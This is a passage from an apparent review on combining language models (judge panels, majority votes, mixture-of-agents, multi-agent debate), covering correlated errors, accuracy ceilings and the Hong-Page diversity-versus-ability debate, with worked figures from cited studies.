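Panels had looked better in earlier work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three cheaper models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. Their agreement with human graders was measured using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on three question sets, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel also cost less than a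 seventh as much.

Kohli reconciles the two studies by distinguishing the average judge, which a panel tends to beat, from the best judge, which it may not. Verga and colleagues' scores mostly fit this. Their panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two question sets and lost to it by 0.006 on the third. Its members were also about equally good, so the weaker ones lowered its scores only slightly, whereas Kohli's SNLI panel lost a 6.5-point lead held by one judge. GPT-4 was easy to beat on this task, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its score on the first question set from 0.627 to 0.725.

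A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Haiku was the best judge on the panel for two of the question sets, and Command R was the best for the other. Finding the best judge for a new task takes labelled examples, which may not exist.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same pattern with newer models. They tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models averaged 74.6%, a majority vote scored 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Three other models also beat the vote. Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer often got enough votes to win.

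At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group has knowledge a vote fails to extract.

Combining only strong judges does not necessarily help either. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models judge whether a solution is correct, given a reference answer. They formed all ten three-member juries from the five most accurate judges. The juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best jury's gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error. All five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so this is a limited test of mixing developers.

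### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The error correlation does not capture this.

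On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because question writers include wrong options that look plausible, and two people with no common training might also fall for the same one.

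On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture, with other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

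Part of this trend may come from the tests. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still miss will have misleading wording or a faulty answer key, and good models will "fail" those together. One question in the Colombian benchmark had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model in 15 got it right. Nobody has shown how much of the trend such questions explain.

Kohli's results also show that judges from different developers can make similar errors. The two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of 0.44, while the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60, the highest in the panel. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

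A developer who picks the most accurate models may therefore get several that fail on the same items. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

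(Similarity also extends to open-ended writing, and it can lead a judge to favour models that resemble it.)

### A ceiling on accuracy

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out how far correlated errors limit a panel of any size. They consider yes-or-no questions and give each model a hidden score on each question:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

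U is the same for all models and represents whatever makes a question easy or hard for them. Each model also has its own ξ. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold t, which depends on the model's accuracy. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores.

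Suppose the panel is extremely large and all its members have the same accuracy a, above 50%. On any one question U is fixed, and each model's ξ is as likely to be positive as negative. If √ρ × U happens to equal t, half the models are wrong. If it is lower, more than half are wrong and the vote fails. The vote therefore fails whenever U is below t/√ρ, and the probability of that is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

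Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so t = Φ⁻¹(1 − a). This is the *error floor*. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the votes can get below it.

For models that are right 70% of the time, t is −0.524. With a latent correlation of 0.4, dividing t by √0.4 gives −0.829, and a standard normal draw falls below that 20.3% of the time. So however many of these models vote, the group can't be right more than about 80% of the time. The table gives the ceiling for other cases.

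| Latent correlation | Each model 70% accurate | Each model 80% accurate | Each model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.0% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 79.7% | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.6 | 75.1% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| 0.8 | 72.1% | 82.7% | 92.4% |

The effective-votes formula uses the correlation between errors, which is weaker than the latent correlation between hidden scores because each score is reduced to right or wrong. At 70% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.4 produces an error correlation of about 0.25. An error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.6, so the ceiling is 75%, not the 80% that a latent correlation of 0.4 would give.

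Kohli's MNLI judges provide a rough check on the formula. They averaged 67.5% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.391, which implies a latent correlation of about 0.59 and a ceiling of about 72% on the vote's accuracy. Their vote scored 72.0%, but the match is partly luck, because the formula assumes two labels and MNLI has three.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated latent correlations for 12 models on medical questions converted to yes-or-no form. The correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. For models that are 80% accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.45 would raise the accuracy ceiling from 83% to 89.5%, so mixing families could help on these questions. The advantage was smaller on a general knowledge test, where correlations were about 0.8 within the OpenAI family and 0.6 to 0.7 across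 families. On classifying film reviews, the correlation averaged 0.90 over all pairs.

They also proposed choosing a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers give the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, the best panel chosen this way had five members and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The strongest model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% alone in one of the runs. The gain is much smaller than expected from the ceilings, probably because the other models were weaker and the formula assumes all models are equally accurate.

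### When correlation depends on the right answer

A panel that reviews code can reject a correct program or approve a faulty one, and its members may share one kind of error more than the other. A single correlation can hide this difference. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured the correlation separately for each kind of error, using 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers.

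In their data, repeated runs of one model at temperature 0.7 had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a vote of three such runs barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. Pairs of open-weight models from different families were much less correlated, averaging 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not, but they were still far from independent.

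Those two averages are close, but the underlying values can differ widely for particular pairs, which affects how to interpret a unanimous vote. In an extreme case, nine models each approve 80% of good items, independently of one another, and all approve the same 20% of bad items. All nine then approve a good item only 13% of the time (0.8⁹) and a bad item 20% of the time. If good and bad items are equally common, a unanimously approved item is probably bad. An item with eight approvals out of nine must be good, because the models never split on a bad item.

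Li and Hai used half of their items to choose how many approvals a panel should require, and tested the choice on the other half. They considered several relative weights for the two kinds of mistake. A simple majority produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the weights, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77.

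## Diversity against ability, in theory and in mixed groups of models

Mixing models can make a group's errors less correlated, but it usually means replacing some copies of the best model with weaker models. Researchers have argued about the same trade-off in teams of people. Hong and Page made the most influential case for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They used a computer simulation and a theorem to argue that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a team of the individually best ones.

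### Problem solvers on a ring

The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution to a problem and has a random height, and higher points are better solutions. A problem solver is a list of three different numbers, such as (5, 12, 4). This solver checks the point 5 ahead and moves there if it is higher. Then it checks 12 ahead, then 4, then 5 again, and it stops when none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. It may stop far below the highest point on the ring. A solver's ability is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

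In a team, one member searches until it gets stuck, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until no member can find a higher point. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with numbers from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. On 1,000 random rings, the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53 out of 100, and nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team did better on 97.6% of the rings.

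The random team wins because the best solvers resemble one another. A team stops only when none of its members' numbers leads to a higher value, so a team with more different numbers is less likely to get stuck. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reported one run with numbers up to 20 and teams of ten. The ten best solvers had only ten different numbers among them, while a sample random team had 19 of the possible 20.

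### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers any problem with a finite set of solutions and a single best one. It makes these assumptions about the pool of solvers:

- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and running it a second time from where it stopped changes nothing.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
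- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Teams again work as a relay, and there are unlimited copies of each solver. Hong and Page conclude that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N for which a team of N₁ solvers drawn at random outperforms a team made up of the N₁ best solvers from a random draw of N.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers:

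| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best, averaging 0.75 over the four starts, while the other two average 0.6875 each. More copies of solver 1 do not help, because they all get stuck at b. But if solver 2 joins, the pair always reaches d. Starting from a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 then moves to c, and solver 1 then moves to d. The two weaker solvers together average 0.8125, more than any number of copies of solver 1.

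Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of the six solvers in the pool, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty rolls choose a random team of fifty. The team has a more than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. If it does, it always finds the best solution, because whenever it reaches any other solution, some member can improve on it. A second team consists of the fifty best solvers from 10,000 rolls. Solver 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so this team is almost certainly all copies of solver 1. They do exactly as well as one copy, which by assumption sometimes fails.

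The "high-ability" team in the proof is therefore one solver repeated, which is a strange way to represent a team of talented people. In *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson guesses that a random selection of NBA players in 2003 would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, whom he considers the best player of the time. Unlike a coach, a developer does have to choose between copies and a mixed group, because a developer can run one model fifty times.

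Because of sampling noise, instances of a model can help one another more than the theorem's copies can. When one run gets stuck, another may find a way forward. If each run has an independent 10% chance of doing so, at least one of fifty will succeed 99.5% of the time. The theorem's conclusion applies best to steps that the model almost never finds, even over many runs.

The relay also assumes that every member can tell which of two solutions is better. Mayo-Wilson notes that under this assumption, adding a member can never make a team worse, although in real life it can. The assumption is reasonable for a computer program that the team can run and time, but much less so for a legal question, where one instance may persuade another to give up a correct answer.

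### Objections to the mathematics

The theorem is false as Hong and Page first stated it. In Thompson's counterexample, two solutions have the same value and are both worse than the best. One solver moves from the first to the second, another moves back, and a third never moves. Some solver can always move to another solution, as the theorem requires, but the team never finds a better one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, and according to Grim and colleagues, Page's 2015 reply showed that this problem is easy to work around.

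Thompson also objects that the corrected theorem is trivial. It assumes that the whole pool together always succeeds and that any one solver sometimes fails, so a team containing the whole pool must beat copies of one solver. Romaniega strengthens this objection by giving a much shorter proof of a version with no random draws. A trivial theorem can still be true and useful, but this one's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the theorem does not show that real teams meet them.

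The result also depends on having unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there is only one of each solver in the example above, and we choose a team of two. The high-ability team must then contain two different solvers, solver 1 and either of the others, which tie for second place. If we break the tie at random, this team averages 0.875, slightly better than the 0.854 average of a random pair. Romaniega also proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity, using a similar framework without copies.

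Thompson also objects that the theorem does not explain the simulation. Suppose all the heights differ and a team is at the second-highest point on the ring. With numbers up to 20, no solver can move on unless the highest point is among the next 20. That is true for only about 1% of random rings, so the simulation almost never meets the theorem's assumptions. Its results are still evidence about random rings and relay teams, but the theorem does not justify extending them to anything else.

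### Objections to its use

Page applied the theorem to hiring in his book *The Difference* (2007). He advised employers choosing 200 people from a pool of thousands to look for difference rather than simply rank applicants by ability. Thompson replied that the theorem has no bearing on such a choice, because the random team in the proof has to be large enough to include the whole pool. With 1,000 equally likely types of applicant, getting one of each would take about 7,500 random picks on average, and the employer would also need to be able to clone applicants.

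In *Making the Difference*, Page argues more broadly that different people bring different tools, which can be more useful in combination. Thompson's objections to the theorem do not refute this broader argument. According to Grim and colleagues, Kuehn (2017) showed that most of her criticisms do not seriously undermine the way political theorists use the result. Romaniega disagrees and argues that the theorem's assumptions are too unrealistic to support the philosopher Hélène Landemore's case for democracy.

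Thompson also argued that randomness, not diversity, explains the simulation. She built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. However, she used Hong and Page's own score, which compares lists position by position. By this score, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, although both check the same three distances. A team can therefore score highly with few different numbers. Singer (2019) defended the view that diversity is responsible, and Grim and colleagues report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

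Their own criticism concerns the meaning of "ability". An expert should do well on new problems of the same kind, but the best solvers on a ring are only lucky, because the heights are random and success on one ring doesn't predict success on the next. On the first random ring they describe, all nine of the best solvers had both 4 and 12 in their lists. On the second and third rings, none of the nine best had either number.

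To allow for real expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights. Solvers that did well on one smooth ring tended to do well on others, and teams of these experts usually beat more diverse teams. Which kind of team won also depended on how the members worked together and how many search methods were available. Mayo-Wilson accepts these results but points out that people rarely know in advance how smooth a real problem is.

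*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication that found Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. A related paper, *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022), attributes this to the models' oversimplified version of problem solving. Language models are closer to Grim and colleagues' experts than to lucky solvers, since a model that does well on one set of mathematics problems will usually do well on another. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer should give up for variety.

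### The diversity prediction theorem

Page is also associated with an equation about groups that average their numerical guesses:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity means the variance of the guesses, which is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. If two people guess 10 and 20 and the truth is 14, their average is 15 and the group's squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Each guess is 5 away from the group's average, so diversity is 25. The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus diversity, or 1 = 26 − 25.

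The equation is always true, whatever the guesses. To derive it, let x be a guess, m the group's average and t the truth. Each member's error can be split into two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

When we square both sides and average over the members, the squares of the two parts become diversity and the group's squared error. The remaining term contains the average of x − m, which is zero because the guesses above the average balance those below it. The members' average squared error therefore equals the group's squared error plus diversity.

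The group's squared error is therefore never greater than the average of its members' squared errors. Although the equation subtracts diversity, making a group more diverse doesn't always reduce its error, because changing a guess also changes the average error. If the second person guesses 30 instead of 20, diversity rises from 25 to 100, but the average error rises from 26 to 136 and the group's error from 1 to 36. If she guesses 18, diversity falls to 16 and the group's error falls to 0.

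| Guesses | Average error of members | Diversity | Error of group | Error of best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 18 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 and 20 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 and 30 | 136 | 100 | 36 | 16 |

All errors are squared. More diversity helps only if it rises by more than the average error. In the last row it doesn't, and the group does worse than its best member. Romaniega describes the roles of ability and diversity in the equation as asymmetric. If the average error is zero, the group must be right, but no amount of diversity guarantees a good result. Romaniega also accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using the equation to argue for diversity.

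When every instance of a model shares a bias, the bias adds to their average error but not to their diversity, so averaging cannot remove it.

### Repeating the best model

Developers can test this trade-off directly with language models, because they can fill the same places in a group with copies of one model or with different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential design for mixed groups, in which models are arranged in layers and each model reads all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. A group of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. In this test, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with a reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length.

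Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether mixing different models caused such gains. In one version of the design, six different models each answered a request and a seventh call, to Qwen1.5-110B, combined the answers, which scored 59.1%. The score was 65.7%, with the same number of calls, when WizardLM-2, the strongest of the six, wrote all six answers and the same Qwen model combined them.

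On their own, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, with an average of 37.3%, so replacing them all with WizardLM-2, the best of the six, raised the average quality of the answers by almost 16 points. At equal budget, repeating WizardLM-2 worked better than mixing the models. The mixed group still beat a single run of WizardLM-2 by six points, so a comparison with only that run would have made mixing look beneficial.

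Li and colleagues also tested three smaller models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B on general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on code and Qwen2-Math-7B on mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures, each of six answers, with answers from the best model for each task. Qwen2-7B combined the answers in every row of the table but the last.

| | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
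| Best model, one run | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Best model repeated | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Best model repeated, and combining its own answers | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than one run of the best model, partly because Qwen2-7B, which combined the answers, was much weaker than the best model on both tasks. Even running the mathematics model repeatedly brought almost no gain over a single run.

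The comparison assumes that the developer knows which model is best for each question. When questions came equally from all three tasks and the group had no information about which task each came from, repeating the best all-round model scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Li and colleagues consider these margins too small to make mixing clearly preferable, but mixing also protects the developer against relying on the wrong model.

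They also tested mixing between models of nearly equal quality. On the knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2%. Qwen2-7B then combined six answers:

- six from Qwen2-7B: 69.0%
- three from each model: 70.7%
- six from Llama 3.1 8B: 71.3%

Li and colleagues count the last result as a win for repetition. However, Qwen combined Llama's answers, so two models took part, and the only group that ran a single model throughout came last. The headline result on AlpacaEval also involved two models, since Qwen combined WizardLM-2's answers. These experiments show that including weak models among those that write the answers can be a mistake, but not that a homogeneous group beats every mixed one.

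In a different test, Li and colleagues had Qwen2-7B combine 30 of its own answers, a few at a time, and then added answers from another model. Accuracy rose by around 2 points when they added answers from Llama, which was about as good as Qwen, but fell by more than 1.5 points when they added answers from the code model, which was about 5 points weaker than Qwen on this test.

Li and colleagues estimated the general trade-off from about 70 groups per task, using different mixtures and temperatures. They measured the quality of a group by the average accuracy of its members and its diversity by how much their outputs differed. With the other factor held constant, an increase of one standard deviation went with these gains in the group's accuracy:

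| | Knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.6 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Diversity | 1.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

Diversity and quality both helped, but quality had the larger effect on every task. A standard deviation depends on which groups the researchers included, so the ratios may not apply to other sets of models.

### Two varied agents against sixteen identical ones

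Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran three small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Each group either voted or held a four-round discussion. In some groups, they also gave each member a persona, a short instruction such as to act as a careful logician.

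Sixteen instances of one model with the same prompt reached 65.3% in a vote, averaged over the three models. Two members with different models and different personas reached 67.7%. The table shows how much each kind of variety added:

| Group | Best vote at any size up to 16 | Best discussion at any size up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
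| Different models, same prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Personas added about half a point to groups that ran one model and five or six points to mixed groups. Yang and colleagues do not explain this difference.

They describe the limits of a group using information theory. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the correct answer Y that remains after reading the question X. If four answers seem equally likely, it is 2 bits. However many outputs Z₁ to Zₙ the group writes, they cannot remove more uncertainty than there was:

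I(Z₁,…,Zₙ; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

This bound applies to every group, so it gives no reason to prefer mixed ones. Taken strictly, it is also empty for a mathematics problem, because the question determines the answer and so H(Y | X) is zero. The bound makes sense only if H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty of a reader who can't work out the answer alone.

The case for variety depends on how much the outputs overlap. If they are independent once the question and the correct answer are fixed, the new information in output i is

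I(Zᵢ; Y | X) − I(Zᵢ; Z₁,…,Zᵢ₋₁ | X)

The first term is what the output would reveal alone, and the second is what it repeats from earlier outputs. Yang and colleagues treat a group as having K *effective channels*, meaning sources that do not repeat one another. If each channel reveals any given piece of missing evidence with probability α, the expected share of uncertainty left after K channels is at most (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% and eight leave at most 6%. The formula explains why gains would shrink as a group grows, but it assumes independent channels and doesn't show that different models provide them.

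### Useful variety and mere variety

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels without knowing the correct answers. A separate model converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they calculate how similar every pair of vectors is. From the table of similarities they obtain a set of numbers called eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, and define

K* = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ)

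where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ. If all the outputs have the same meaning, K* is 1. If n outputs are completely unrelated, it is n. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is about 1.22. It measures how different the texts are, whereas the number of effective votes measures how often members are wrong together.

The two can diverge, as the results for votes on ARC, a set of school science questions, show:

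| Group | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Varying only the personas raised K* three times as much as varying the models did, but varying the models improved accuracy far more. A persona can change how an instance writes without changing its answer.

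Yang and colleagues therefore calculated K* separately for correct and wrong outputs. Across their experiments, the number of members and the type of group explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* as a predictor raised this to 21%, and adding K* for correct outputs instead raised it to 39%. Also including K* for wrong outputs made almost no difference. They conclude that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps.

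That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. K* cannot exceed the number of outputs it covers, so K* for correct outputs must be 1 if only one of sixteen members is right, and its upper limit rises as more members answer correctly. The measure therefore partly reflects the accuracy it is supposed to predict.

A vote also counts only the members' answers, so two correct answers count the same whether the members used one method or two. Different methods can still help if they make the members fail on different questions, but K* for correct outputs doesn't measure that directly. Computing it also requires the answer key, so a developer cannot use it to choose a group for new questions.

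### Why the two results differ

The two papers use different baselines. Li and colleagues compared each mixture with repeated answers from the best available model. Yang and colleagues' figure of 65.3% for sixteen identical members is an average over groups that each ran one of three models, so it is lower than the best model's score. A mixed group can beat that average just because it includes the best model.

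Yang and colleagues give separate scores for each model on Formal Logic, a 126-question multiple-choice test. The table compares the mixed group's votes with those of the best of the three single-model groups of the same size.

| Members | Best single model, same prompt | Mixed, same prompt | Best single model, personas | Mixed, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
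| 4 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

When all members had the same prompt, mixing models raised the scores of groups of four or more by about four to six points. When members had personas, mixing made little difference, as the largest gap was four points, or five questions. Two varied members scored 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for sixteen identical instances of the best model, but two instances of Llama with the same prompt also beat those sixteen, with 45.2%.

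Yang and colleagues also report that a mixed group of eight beat the best single-model group of eight by 14.3 points. This comparison uses scores after discussion, when the Qwen group scored about 12 points lower than in a vote and the Llama group about 17 points lower. The Mistral group's score hardly changed. The mixed group scored 53.2% after discussion, while eight instances of Llama with personas scored 52.4% in a simple vote. Mixing models and having them discuss therefore got one more question right than that vote did.

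Personas had an unusually large effect on Formal Logic, so they must have added little on the other six tests. The gain was even larger for GPT-5-mini, which scored 0–6% with the plain prompt and 35–55% with personas. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the plain prompt probably caused a separate problem, such as answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

The two studies also differed in how far apart their models were in quality. The weakest of the six models in Li and colleagues' main test scored less than half as much as the strongest. Yang and colleagues' three models were close on Formal Logic, where a vote among sixteen identical instances scored between 42.1% and 44.4%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues' scores also rose, by about two points, when they added a second model of similar quality. The results are therefore compatible. Mixing can help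 when the models are about equally good, and it tends to hurt when it brings in much weaker ones.

Model size may also matter. Yang and colleagues' main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Li and colleagues used models of about that size and several much larger ones. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, whose errors may overlap more.

The ceilings on voting with correlated errors show roughly how large a gap in accuracy can be before lower correlation no longer makes up for it. A group of models that are each 80% accurate, with a latent correlation of 0.8, has a ceiling of 82.7%. Replacing them with models that are 70% accurate and have a correlation of 0.4 would lower the ceiling to 79.7%.

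## Discussion among instances

In a *discussion*, instances read one another's answers and revise their own before the group settles on a result. An instance that has found the flaw in everyone else's argument can therefore change their answers, whereas a vote counts only the answers, not the reasoning, and would give that instance one vote. Most papers call this kind of discussion multi-agent debate, even when no instance is told to disagree.

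### The protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the usual form:

1. Each instance answers the question alone.
2. Each instance receives the others' answers, including their reasoning, with a request to update its own.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the instances still disagree, a vote decides.

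In one example, two instances were asked for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance made mistakes in its algebra and answered 225. The other calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this solution, the first instance corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it agreed on 595.

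Their main experiments used three instances of ChatGPT and two rounds:

| | Arithmetic | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One run that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion among three | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion's lead over a vote on GSM8K may be noise, since the reported margins of error are about four points, but its lead on arithmetic is too large for that. Du and colleagues also found questions that every instance first answered wrong but the group eventually answered right, which a vote cannot do. However, the discussion produced at least twice as many responses as the vote, so the two methods did not have equal budgets.

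Du and colleagues noticed that the instances were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Most later work kept the same design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers have settled on groups in which each instance reads the others' answers word for word and a final vote decides the outcome. They did so by convention, without systematically comparing the alternatives.

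### Discussion against a vote

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the first broad doubt about discussion in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023). They ran several kinds of discussion with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions and found no reliable advantage over a vote or other ways of combining independent answers. With the best settings for each test, Du and colleagues' protocol scored 64% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 60% for a vote. On the medical questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, the protocol scored 73%, against 78% for a vote.

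Settings that worked well on one test often failed on another. When Smit and colleagues chose the settings using other tests of the same kind, nearly every method beat a single run on medical questions, but most did worse than a single run on non-medical questions. In one design, a "devil" had to contradict the first instance even when that instance was right, and the final answers were less accurate than the first instance's initial answers. Adjusting how readily the instances agreed improved the results considerably, so Smit and colleagues concluded that discussion may be hard to tune rather than inherently worse.

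Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of exchanging them. They had five instances answer questions from seven benchmarks and took a vote, then had the instances discuss for two, three or five rounds and took another vote. In some versions each instance read all the others' answers, in others it read only some of them, and in others a central instance combined the answers.

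A single run of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1%, compared with 73.8% for the best version of discussion and 76.9% for the vote without discussion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

Most of the vote's lead came from two benchmarks. The table compares it with two rounds of discussion in which everyone read everyone:

| | Qwen, vote | Qwen, discussion | Llama, vote | Llama, discussion |
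|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Average of the other five | 69.1% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 64.7% |

On the other five, discussion did slightly better for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama. Overall, discussion seems to have helped little on most questions and substantially hurt performance on calculations.

Whether discussion beats voting can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from the text. When Choi and colleagues told every instance to put its answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K with a vote and 88.7% with discussion. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, it scored 67.0% with a vote and 75.3% with discussion. Some of the early gains from discussion may therefore have come from clearer formatting rather than better reasoning.

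Choi and colleagues also tested two more capable models on some of the benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best discussion 94.0%. With three instances of GPT-4, voting and discussion scored within about one point of each other on arithmetic, commonsense questions and sentence completion.

### Why counting answers adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which an instance's belief is a count for each possible answer. The instance gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. Each time the instance reads an answer from another instance, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

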